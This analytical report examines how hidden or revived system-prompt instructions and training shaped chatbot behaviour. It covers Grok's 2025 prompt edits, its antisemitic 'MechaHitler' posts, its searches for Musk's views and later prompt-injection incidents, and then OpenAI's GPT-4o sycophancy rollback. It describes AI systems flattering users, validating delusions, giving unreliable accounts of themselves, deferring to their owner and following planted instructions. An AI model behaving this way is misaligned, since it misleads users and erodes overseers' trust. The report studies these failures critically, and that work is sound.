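Many users asked Grok what was going on, and the press widely quoted its answers, which were inconsistent. On Wednesday it told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide". By Thursday morning it told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". It gave CNN a third explanation, that it sometimes failed to "pivot away from the incorrect topic" once it had introduced one. After xAI's statement, it blamed "some rogue employee". When a journalist asked whether that employee was Musk, it answered that the "big boss" would not need to "sneak around like some intern".

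A language model can copy text from its input, which is how the February line came to light. The input doesn't include the reasons for an edit or the editor's identity, so the model's answers about them are weak evidence, as was Gemini's account of its image prompts. Grok can also read X, where thousands of people were discussing whether somebody had tampered with it. Futurism describes a conversation in which Grok cited users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. A reporter who then quotes Grok as a witness is repeating claims from those posts and reports. The remark about a rogue employee came after xAI's statement and probably has no better source.

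The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it called the "verbatim" text of its prompt, including an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide'". The text could be an accurate copy, as Walls's screenshots were, and it fits both Grok's replies and xAI's description of the edit. Platformer nonetheless warned against believing it. In February an executive confirmed the recovered line within hours, but nobody at xAI confirmed Tufekci's text, so its accuracy is unknown.

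### Did someone act alone?

The claim that a "rogue employee" changed Grok's prompt in May came partly from the press and from Grok itself. xAI's statement mentions a modification but does not say who made it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out this omission. Newsday's version of an Associated Press story says that an employee made the change, while Cheddar's version of the same story says it was "someone — the company didn't say who". However, xAI also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which strongly implies that an employee was responsible.

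The explanation fits much of what happened. Someone working alone and in a hurry would probably write a clumsy instruction and skip the tests that would have exposed it. A company that had deliberately adopted the February rule would have had some reason to defend it, or at least to hesitate before withdrawing it, but xAI withdrew it the same day. Most companies also wouldn't choose to have their chatbot bring up South Africa with users asking about baseball.

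It reveals little about permissions, though. VentureBeat reported that after the February edit, the former xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker asked publicly, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another user, Chet Long, replied that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Babuschkin's own account supported both views. He said the employee had asked nobody for confirmation, but The Decoder also reports that the change slipped through a review before a larger update went live. If there was a review, at least one other person had the chance to see a line protecting the company's owner and either missed it or let it pass.

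By May, xAI said it had a review process and that somebody had got around it. In a code review, a second engineer has to approve a change before it takes effect. The editor may have had direct access to the live system, where no approval was needed, an account that could override the check, or enough seniority that nobody objected. These explanations would point to very different people, and xAI did not say which was correct. It knew the time of the edit to within minutes, so it presumably had a log, and such logs usually record which account made a change.

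The critics mainly suspected Musk. On May 13 he had shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road, which the original poster said stood for murdered white farmers. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses belonged to a monument to farmers of all races. The strange replies began the next day. Gizmodo suggests that Musk ordered the edit or made it himself. It adds that in 2023, after a post by President Biden got 29 million views and one by Musk got 9 million, Musk had engineers change what X showed its users.

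Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof Musk was behind the edit. The time of the edit isn't evidence either way, since Musk was travelling in the Gulf, where it was early afternoon, which jokes about his late nights overlooked. Grok's joke about the intern is worthless as testimony, but it contains a fair argument that an owner who wants a line in the prompt can order it and doesn't need to evade a review. The 2023 story supports this argument as much as it supports Gizmodo's suspicion, because Musk gave his engineers an open order then. But "unauthorized" is xAI's own word, and it would also fit a change that a senior person demanded and nobody formally approved.

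Mowshowitz thinks the employee in February could have acted without an order from Musk. In his reading, the employee had absorbed xAI's culture and was doing what Musk would presumably want, which he calls "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent". Staff had just added an official line to stop Grok from saying that Musk or Trump deserved to die, and the employee then added one to stop it from calling them liars. The second line went much further, because it shielded two named men from criticism, while a refusal to say who deserves death can protect everyone equally. Still, someone at xAI could have thought it would help. Gizmodo allows that staff may also have acted on their own in May, after watching Grok correct Musk in public.

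Mowshowitz adds that even if Babuschkin was right about the culprit, xAI is still at fault for letting people who did not yet understand its values deploy a new system prompt on their own. He also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asked readers to imagine that someone had found "do not criticize Sam Altman or Joe Biden" in an OpenAI prompt. Few of xAI's supporters would have accepted the explanation that a former Google employee had acted alone.

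If xAI's controls were weak in February and stayed weak, a second unapproved edit within three months was quite likely, so it gives no reason to think that Babuschkin lied about the first. But it does discredit his claim that "the system is working as it should". Either xAI had no effective review in February and then built one that failed within twelve weeks, or it had one all along that failed twice.

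The two edits served Musk's reputation and one of his favourite causes. Careless or mischievous employees with no common motive would probably have caused more varied trouble. This makes pure accident less likely and favours the explanations that involve Musk's wishes, whether he expressed them or his staff guessed them. The evidence is not enough to tell which, and two cases are not many. There may also have been other edits that served nobody in particular and so attracted less attention. In July, after a third scandal, Mowshowitz had lost patience, and wrote in *No, Grok, No* that "three (escalating) times is enemy action".

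### What readable instructions caught

xAI's best defence is that users could catch the February edit at all. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," Babuschkin wrote, "because we believe users should be able to see" what xAI asks of Grok. A user found the line, an executive confirmed it and the company withdrew it, all on a Sunday. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, gives xAI "serious props" for admitting the change and for doing little to protect the prompt, since the company could have tried to persuade everyone that nothing had happened.

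In February, xAI was not publishing Grok's prompts, although The Independent called them public and Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, described them as open for users to review. Users could read them because Grok would repeat them, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Babuschkin said that without this instruction, Grok would recite its prompt unasked and annoy people. Mowshowitz found that partly convincing, but pointed out that xAI could have told Grok to reveal the prompt only when asked. Willison noted that by July, Babuschkin's post about not protecting prompts was gone from X.

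Readable instructions also help only if someone reads them in time. The February rule was hard to detect from Grok's answers and came to light only when someone recovered its text. The May answers were so odd that everyone noticed, but the public did not get a confirmed text of the instructions. If whoever made the May edit had confined it to questions about South Africa, Grok's answers might have looked like ordinary caution on a contested subject. The investor Paul Graham, who guessed on the day of the May incident that a recent patch was to blame, worried that widely used AIs might be "editorialized on the fly" by the people who control them.

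In May, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, which would save users from having to extract them, but editing the prompt is only one way to change a chatbot's answers. In April, The Decoder had asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now said this was hard to determine, even when the reporter rephrased the question, although according to xAI the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the model's output, but it had asked only a handful of questions, and an ordinary model update or different search results might have had the same effect. When someone later urged xAI to be open about such controls as well, Babuschkin replied, "Good point," but the three measures the company had announced did not include this.

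## Grok in July 2025: instructions missing from the published prompts

Less than two months after xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, the bot spent a day posting antisemitic abuse on X. Outsiders found a new line about "politically incorrect" claims in the published prompt and blamed it. Four days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which it said a code update had activated by accident. At least one of those instructions had never appeared in the published prompts.

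### From the update to the posts

On July 4, 2025, Musk told X users that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that they should notice a difference. He did not say what had changed. Ha (2025) noted in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* that Musk had earlier promised to retrain the chatbot, complaining that its training had included "far too much garbage". He had also asked X users to share "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

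Part of the change soon appeared in Grok's public instructions, which xAI updated over the holiday weekend, according to PolitiFact. One new line told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. By Tuesday morning, users were complaining of a rightward tilt. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

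Grok's posts became much worse later that day, July 8. Jewish Insider reported that for hours Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) explains that the name comes from a character in the video game Wolfenstein. In one widely viewed thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and implied that her Jewish-sounding surname explained it. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would deal with this best, Grok named Hitler.

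That afternoon xAI disabled the bot on X. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompts on GitHub. The Ars Technica story *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who noticed the deletion and suggested that the line might have caused the posts. Grok's replies to users said that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", but those replies may have been based only on Musk's announcement.

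### The revived instructions

xAI apologised "deeply" on Saturday, July 12, for what it called Grok's "horrific behavior". Its explanation concerned the software that combines a post tagging @grok, the rest of the thread and xAI's instructions into the model's input.

The web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement. According to the statement, xAI updated code that runs "upstream" of the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. The update unexpectedly appended eleven instructions that the company had retired but not deleted from its code. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other service that used the model.

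To find the cause, the company ran "ablations", experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. Based on the results, xAI blamed three lines, which Willison quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them. The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat information from the original post. The eight lines that xAI did not blame included rules against adding links and against promising users that Grok would do something for them.

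Together, the three lines could plausibly make a bot echo extremists, even though none of them mentions Jews, race or any political party. Suppose someone posts a sneering remark about an ethnic group and another user tags Grok underneath, which puts the thread in the model's input. Grok is supposed to reflect the tone of the post, so it replies in a sneering tone. It must not repeat the post, so it can't just paraphrase the insult and has to add something, most likely another stereotype. The line about giving offence removes a reason to hold back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread and helps set the tone for the next one. xAI described much the same effect, saying that the lines made the bot reinforce users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

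This post-mortem is far more detailed than the one xAI offered in May, but the company did not release the results of its experiments, so readers still have to take its word. It also quoted the instructions carelessly. Its list of appended lines includes "You tell like it is", which becomes "You tell it like it is" a few paragraphs later. It also puts quotation marks around an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, although none of the eleven lines contains those words. These slips don't change the meaning much, but they matter because the statement is the only public record of the instructions.

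xAI did not say who made the update or who approved it. It did say that it tests the bot from end to end before releasing changes, and that it tries out the bot's prompt on the range of personas found on X. Either this update skipped those tests or it passed them. In a letter to members of Congress in August, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the fault "a bug, plain and simple" that "deviated sharply from the rigorous processes" the company uses. That wording suggests the update skipped the tests, but Lim did not say so directly. The round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI had promised in May did not prevent a delay of at least three hours between the first internal alarm and the shutdown.

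### What GitHub did not show

On the day xAI gave its explanation, Willison compared it with the company's public GitHub repository, which keeps every earlier version of each file. The line about offending politically correct people did not appear in any version of the published prompts.

Willison's two later updates to the post concern only whether Grok 4 Heavy was refusing to reveal its prompt, so they do not affect this finding. He also made the point in a correction to an earlier entry in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, an archive of his notes on the model.

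The absence could be innocent if xAI retired the line before it opened the repository in mid-May, because the history would then never have contained it. The word "deprecated" suggests something like this. Another of the eleven revived lines, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority, matches wording that xAI published in May. The revived text may have been an older draft of the same prompt, and staff may have cut the line about giving offence before publishing the prompt. But xAI may instead have been using unpublished instructions alongside the published ones all along, and the company's statement does not settle which explanation is correct.

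Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was more critical. He wrote that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after the South Africa incident, but that the company turned out not to publish all of them. He is plainly right about the 16 hours, but whether he is right about the months before depends on when the line was last in use.

Willison blamed a manual process. If employees copy prompts to GitHub by hand, the repository shows what they believe the bot is running, and on the night of July 7 they were wrong. He recommended that the repository update itself whenever xAI deploys new prompts, which would catch edits that somebody forgot to publish or published late. It might not have caught the July fault, because code added the extra lines to the prompt, and a system that copied only the approved prompt file would have missed them. To catch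 them, xAI would have needed to record the complete text that reached the model.

The published prompt also misled people who took it seriously. On July 10, Willison's best guess was that the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were "the root of the problem". This was reasonable given the evidence, and he corrected it when xAI's account appeared. If xAI had said nothing, his guess would probably have become the accepted explanation, because readers who find a plausible cause in an incomplete published prompt have little reason to look for another.

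### What set off the posts?

xAI's account fits the timing of the worst posts better than the published line does. NPR dates the change to the published prompt to Sunday, July 6. Grok was drawing complaints by then, but the praise of Hitler came on Tuesday, after the code update on Monday night. xAI also put the "politically incorrect" line back. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, a Verge story, says the company removed it only briefly, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised version that asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". If that line had been enough to produce July 8, restoring it should have brought the posts back. The comparison isn't clean, since xAI had meanwhile rebuilt the bot's code and said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it.

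The code update can't explain everything, however. On Saturday, July 5, Grok told a user about "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" in Hollywood films. When another user pressed it to name the group responsible, it pointed to "Jewish executives", Fast Company (2025) reports. Ha's story about these replies appeared on July 6, a day before the update, so unless xAI got its own dates wrong, the retired instructions came too late to cause them. The Saturday reply also predates Sunday's change to the published prompt, but that change may already have been live. With manual publication, a line can be in use before it reaches GitHub, and Musk had announced the improved Grok on Friday.

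Musk pointed to users as a third cause. He wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Some of the evidence supports him. The questions about Hollywood and about a historical figure were leading, and xAI's explanation also depends on users having written hateful posts for Grok to mirror.

The Steinberg thread is harder to blame on users. In Jewish Insider's account, Grok made the remark about the surname first, and a user then asked what it meant. The person was apparently fictional, and CBS News reports that Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, so someone may well have been trying to provoke it. But several users told Grok that it had identified the wrong woman. It admitted the error several times and then kept making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had merely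 been eager to please, it would have followed the people correcting it, at least in those conversations. Musk's explanation also shifts attention from the company to the public, although the company is responsible for making a bot that is available under every post on X hard to manipulate.

In an objection that Willison added to his notes, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that it was credulous to blame a system prompt, because similar small changes do not push other companies' models into Nazism and rape fantasies. Even if the prompt unlocked the behaviour, he argued, xAI must have taken a much looser approach to making its model safe. In July, members of Congress similarly asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data.

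Lim replied that the incident had involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". That may be true, but it only addresses what changed on July 7. Bicking had asked why an unchanged model praised Hitler so readily when instructed to be engaging. Most likely, the retired lines turned a slanted bot into an abusive one, and the model's training did too little to prevent this. The published line may also have made the shift easier. xAI accepted responsibility only for the effect of the retired lines.

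### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts, and users soon caught it doing something that looked like the work of a hidden order. When someone asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and used them as a source. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. A question about the best type of mango did not produce one.

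Five months earlier, Grok's prompt had contained an instruction protecting Musk, so users had good reason to suspect another. But Grok 4's prompt did not mention Musk's opinions, and for contentious subjects it called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". This is not decisive on its own, because the repository had just turned out to be missing instructions. More usefully, The Decoder reports that when a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources and included tables of arguments for and against. A standing instruction to consult Musk on controversial topics would probably have applied to both questions.

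According to Willison, Grok had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred from this that an opinion attributed to "you" should match Musk's. xAI gave a similar account on July 15, saying that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with them. In a comment in the published prompt two days earlier, xAI had written that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model. In the meantime, it added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

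In this case the company's instruction fixed the problem. The same statement addressed another odd behavior that also had no hidden instruction behind it. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July 8 posts and returned "MechaHitler". An earlier version's output had thus shaped Grok 4's answers through search results. xAI told Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked".

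None of this shows that xAI was neutral about Musk, since it could have trained Grok to defer to him. The model might also have picked up the habit by accident, from a general tendency to stay consistent with its maker. By promising to fix the model, xAI conceded that the behaviour came at least partly from training. Outsiders had little information about that training because xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing. No employee had written an order to defer to Musk, so the better question was who had tested Grok 4 on political subjects before its release, and what they had seen.

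### The repository since November 2025

For a while, xAI largely kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, credited xAI with regularly publishing the full prompts. xAI's public repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. Of the eight companies assessed, only Anthropic also received credit. The institute mentioned the February and May edits but not the line missing from the published prompts in July.

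The releases stopped that same month. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page dated the last update to the prompts November 18, 2025. The company was still using GitHub and had updated several of its other repositories in the previous few weeks. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated profile of the repository, describes it as "actively updated" but lists the last change as six months old.

xAI kept releasing products in the meantime. xAI's own news page shows it offering Grok 4.6 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026, along with a new product called Grok Bot. A repository that nobody had touched since November 2025 can't contain any instruction written for them. It is conceivable that xAI ran new models for ten months on unchanged prompts, but it had edited the prompts several times in July 2025 alone. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major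 AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products.

xAI did release other instructions in July 2026, when it opened the entire code of Grok Build, its programming assistant. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that this came hours after an outcry over the tool, which could upload the whole folder in which a user ran it, passwords included. As in May 2025, the company became more open right after a scandal. That is better than not opening up at all, but it tells users little about what the company will disclose when nobody is angry.

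404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website unintentionally exposed the prompts for several of its AI personas. One prompt explicitly told the persona to convince users that conspiracy theories were true, such as the belief that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. In this case, a company instruction did account for alarming answers. Users who choose to chat with a conspiracy theorist presumably expect conspiracy theories, though perhaps not a deliberate effort to convince them.

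The Grok incidents of 2026 have had other explanations. In August, the bot posted false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports Grok's own explanation that users had planted instructions. An earlier IBTimes UK story linked the posts to users' profile biographies. If these accounts are correct, the company did not write the instructions that Grok followed.

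Grok's diagnosis has some independent support. In a 2024 report included in Willison's archive, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, all of which users can set themselves. Rehberger had reported several related weaknesses to xAI, which closed every report as "informational". When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, Willison called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack, because Grok appeared to search X for relevant posts whenever it answered.

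Later that August, Grok gave users nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over sexualised images. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes an allegation about a product mode, not a hidden instruction in a prompt. No public account has traced any of these three cases to a system prompt edit. But the published prompts were at least nine months old by August, so outsiders could no longer compare the company's explanation with its own record, as Willison did in July 2025.

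## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback, April 2025

About ten weeks before Grok called itself MechaHitler, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT praise almost anything its users said. The case only partly concerns hidden instructions, because OpenAI blamed post-training in its post-mortem. But the company fixed the system prompt first, and one employee said the prompt was also part of the cause.

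### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

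Complaints began immediately. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". A Reddit user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" (Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). In a more worrying exchange, ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions (VentureBeat, 2025).

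These users were joking or testing the chatbot, and their screenshots can't show how often it behaved this way with serious users. But OpenAI conceded that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI had decided by Sunday, April 27, to withdraw the update. Staff edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports. The company published a short explanation the same day and a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

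The rollback did not end the sycophancy. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI described GG as "more balanced", but this was true only by comparison with HH. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them.

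### How flattery came to score higher

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short post of April 29, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records that a user liked one reply, but not how the advice turned out, such as whether a business failed a year later.

According to OpenAI's May 2 post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. The update also introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so training now rewarded answers that users would probably approve of. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

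Two training changes can each be harmless alone but make a model flatter users when combined, as in this invented example. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter. The main reward gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a reward for users' approval gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The approval reward starts with no weight, and each change shifts 20 percentage points of the total weight to it from the main reward. With either change alone, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64.

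Training can turn a reward lead of 0.02 into a large change in behaviour. Companies commonly train a model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a formal analysis of learning from human preferences, uses this set-up. Training that fully achieves this goal multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the gap in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.02 and β is 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to flatter once for every four honest answers would flatter about 65% of the time. OpenAI has not published its weights or penalty, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate what happened in April.

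That analysis defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals, and excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. Experimenters can easily test for this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. The definition covers only some of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because advice such as "you should quit your job tonight" can't be marked as true or false.

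The explanation comes only from OpenAI, which called it an "early assessment" of changes that "may have played a part". Employees gave the reporters a simpler account, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with the post-mortem but also comes from inside the company. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. But the April 29 post describes learning from such clicks as part of how the company shapes its models, so what was new may have been the separate reward signal.

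### Why the tests passed the update

Before release, OpenAI's safety evaluations of the update mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, rather than harm to ordinary users, such as a person asking for advice about a café. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet built that work into its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

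The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets a new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. HH did best among the candidates. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of feedback the training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the result was weak evidence that the update was safe.

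The people who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the newspaper, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

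Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test reports, and the article does not give a precise date for the channel. But if staff were already discussing sycophancy by name before the launch, OpenAI's phrase understates the warning, and the company may have overruled a specific objection, which is a different mistake from ignoring a vague feeling.

OpenAI wrote in its post that it had to choose between releasing an update with good metrics and holding it back because some testers disliked it. It released the update, which it called "the wrong call." Neither Google in 2024 nor xAI in 2025 described a decision of its own so directly. OpenAI did not say in the post who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but the reporters do not say that he made the final decision.

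Instead of choosing between its testers and its users that week, OpenAI could have delayed the release and written a test for what the testers had described. The user data still deserved some weight, because a few employees with strong feelings about tone should not automatically override the users who tried the model. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said after the rollback that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich version for brainstorming and design.

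### The prompt before and after

The evidence about the prompt comes from outsiders. A user who posts as @elder_plinius recovered ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after the Sunday edit, and Willison compared the two versions. The earlier version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The edit replaced these with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

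The comparison seemed to show that the line about the user's vibe had caused the sycophancy, but OpenAI later confirmed that it had not. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The explanation had seemed more plausible because of a post by the OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". On April 30, Willison decided to believe, "in the absence of a denial", that removing the line was part of the fix. He later added a correction.

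As with Grok in July, a careful reader identified the wrong cause because a recovered or published line fitted the behaviour. The recovered texts appear to be accurate, since OpenAI confirmed the edit and discussed the phrase without disputing its presence. They show what the company changed on Sunday night but don't explain what had gone wrong on Friday.

McLaughlin's account and the post-mortem can still both be true. OpenAI denied that one phrase was the cause, while McLaughlin had blamed the launch message without saying which part. An old instruction can also have a new effect when the model changes. In March, "match the user's vibe" may have made GPT-4o more informal. After a month of training that rewarded approval, the same words could have led it to echo a user's excitement about a terrible plan. OpenAI's later goblin problem had a similar mixture of causes.

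Two observations suggest that training was the larger cause. If the phrase really was old, ChatGPT had run with it for some time without praising everything, so the phrase alone was not enough. OpenAI also went ahead with the rollback even though it said the new prompt had reduced much of the harm. The new prompt's success is only weak evidence that the old prompt was the cause, because the new one both removed an instruction to match the user and added an order not to flatter, which could have worked whatever the cause was.

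OpenAI could separate the effects of the model update and the old instruction by testing the March and April models, each with the instruction and with it removed without a replacement. If the April model flattered users much more with the instruction than without it, McLaughlin would be right that the prompt contributed, while equal flattery would rule the prompt out as a cause. OpenAI's posts report no such test, and outsiders could not run one after the company withdrew the April model.

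In a Reddit question session that VentureBeat reported, Jang said prompts were too blunt a tool for behaviour as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, so OpenAI was turning more to training. That may well produce a better chatbot, but @elder_plinius can't recover the choices the company makes through training.

### What OpenAI had told users

Altman had mentioned the April update on X, and OpenAI's release notes had an entry for April 25. BGR printed the entry while users were still complaining, so OpenAI did not write it after the fact. The entry described "subtle changes to the way it responds", which made ChatGPT "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", but did not mention flattery.

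In May, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had lacked information; it had expected the change to be subtle. It had already given a broader reason for the lack of detail in an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, which said that it would like to describe exactly how a new version's answers differ, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* quotes OpenAI calling model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort".

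Telling users how a new version differs is difficult when nobody has noticed or named the difference, but Model Behavior had noticed one in HH. OpenAI could have told users in one sentence that the new version was more eager to continue conversations and to agree with them.

The prompt edit was less visible than the update. Users learned about it from McLaughlin's post and the recovered texts, and OpenAI officially described it five days later. Neither of OpenAI's posts quotes the old or new prompt. In July, xAI quoted the lines it blamed, so OpenAI's post-mortem, though longer and more thoughtful, is less informative in this respect.

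### The promises and the later record

OpenAI made several commitments on May 2 that outsiders can at least partly check:

- It would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.
- It would communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not".
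- It would explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates.

The best public evidence for the launch-blocking promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had improved on laziness but got worse in two other ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. Deception was among the behaviours OpenAI had named in 2025, and this time OpenAI did not let an improvement elsewhere justify the release. But the public knows about this case because OpenAI talked about it. The public would not learn of a launch that went ahead over testers' objections unless employees spoke to reporters, as they did about HH.

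OpenAI later started testing for sycophancy. It made GPT-5 warmer on August 15, 2025, and its *ChatGPT release notes* gave examples of the new manner, such as "Good question", and said internal evaluations had found no increase in sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article published by PCWPlus in October 2026, repeats OpenAI's figures for the earlier improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and early measurements from real use showed falls of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

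These are the company's own measurements, and the August note defines sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". A chatbot can agree with a delusion without flattering the user, so a test built on that definition could miss such agreement. OpenAI addressed such cases separately. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company updated its Model Spec in October 2025 to make clear that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

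The incentive that favoured HH remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not explain in the note how the chatbot had come to use such phrasing.

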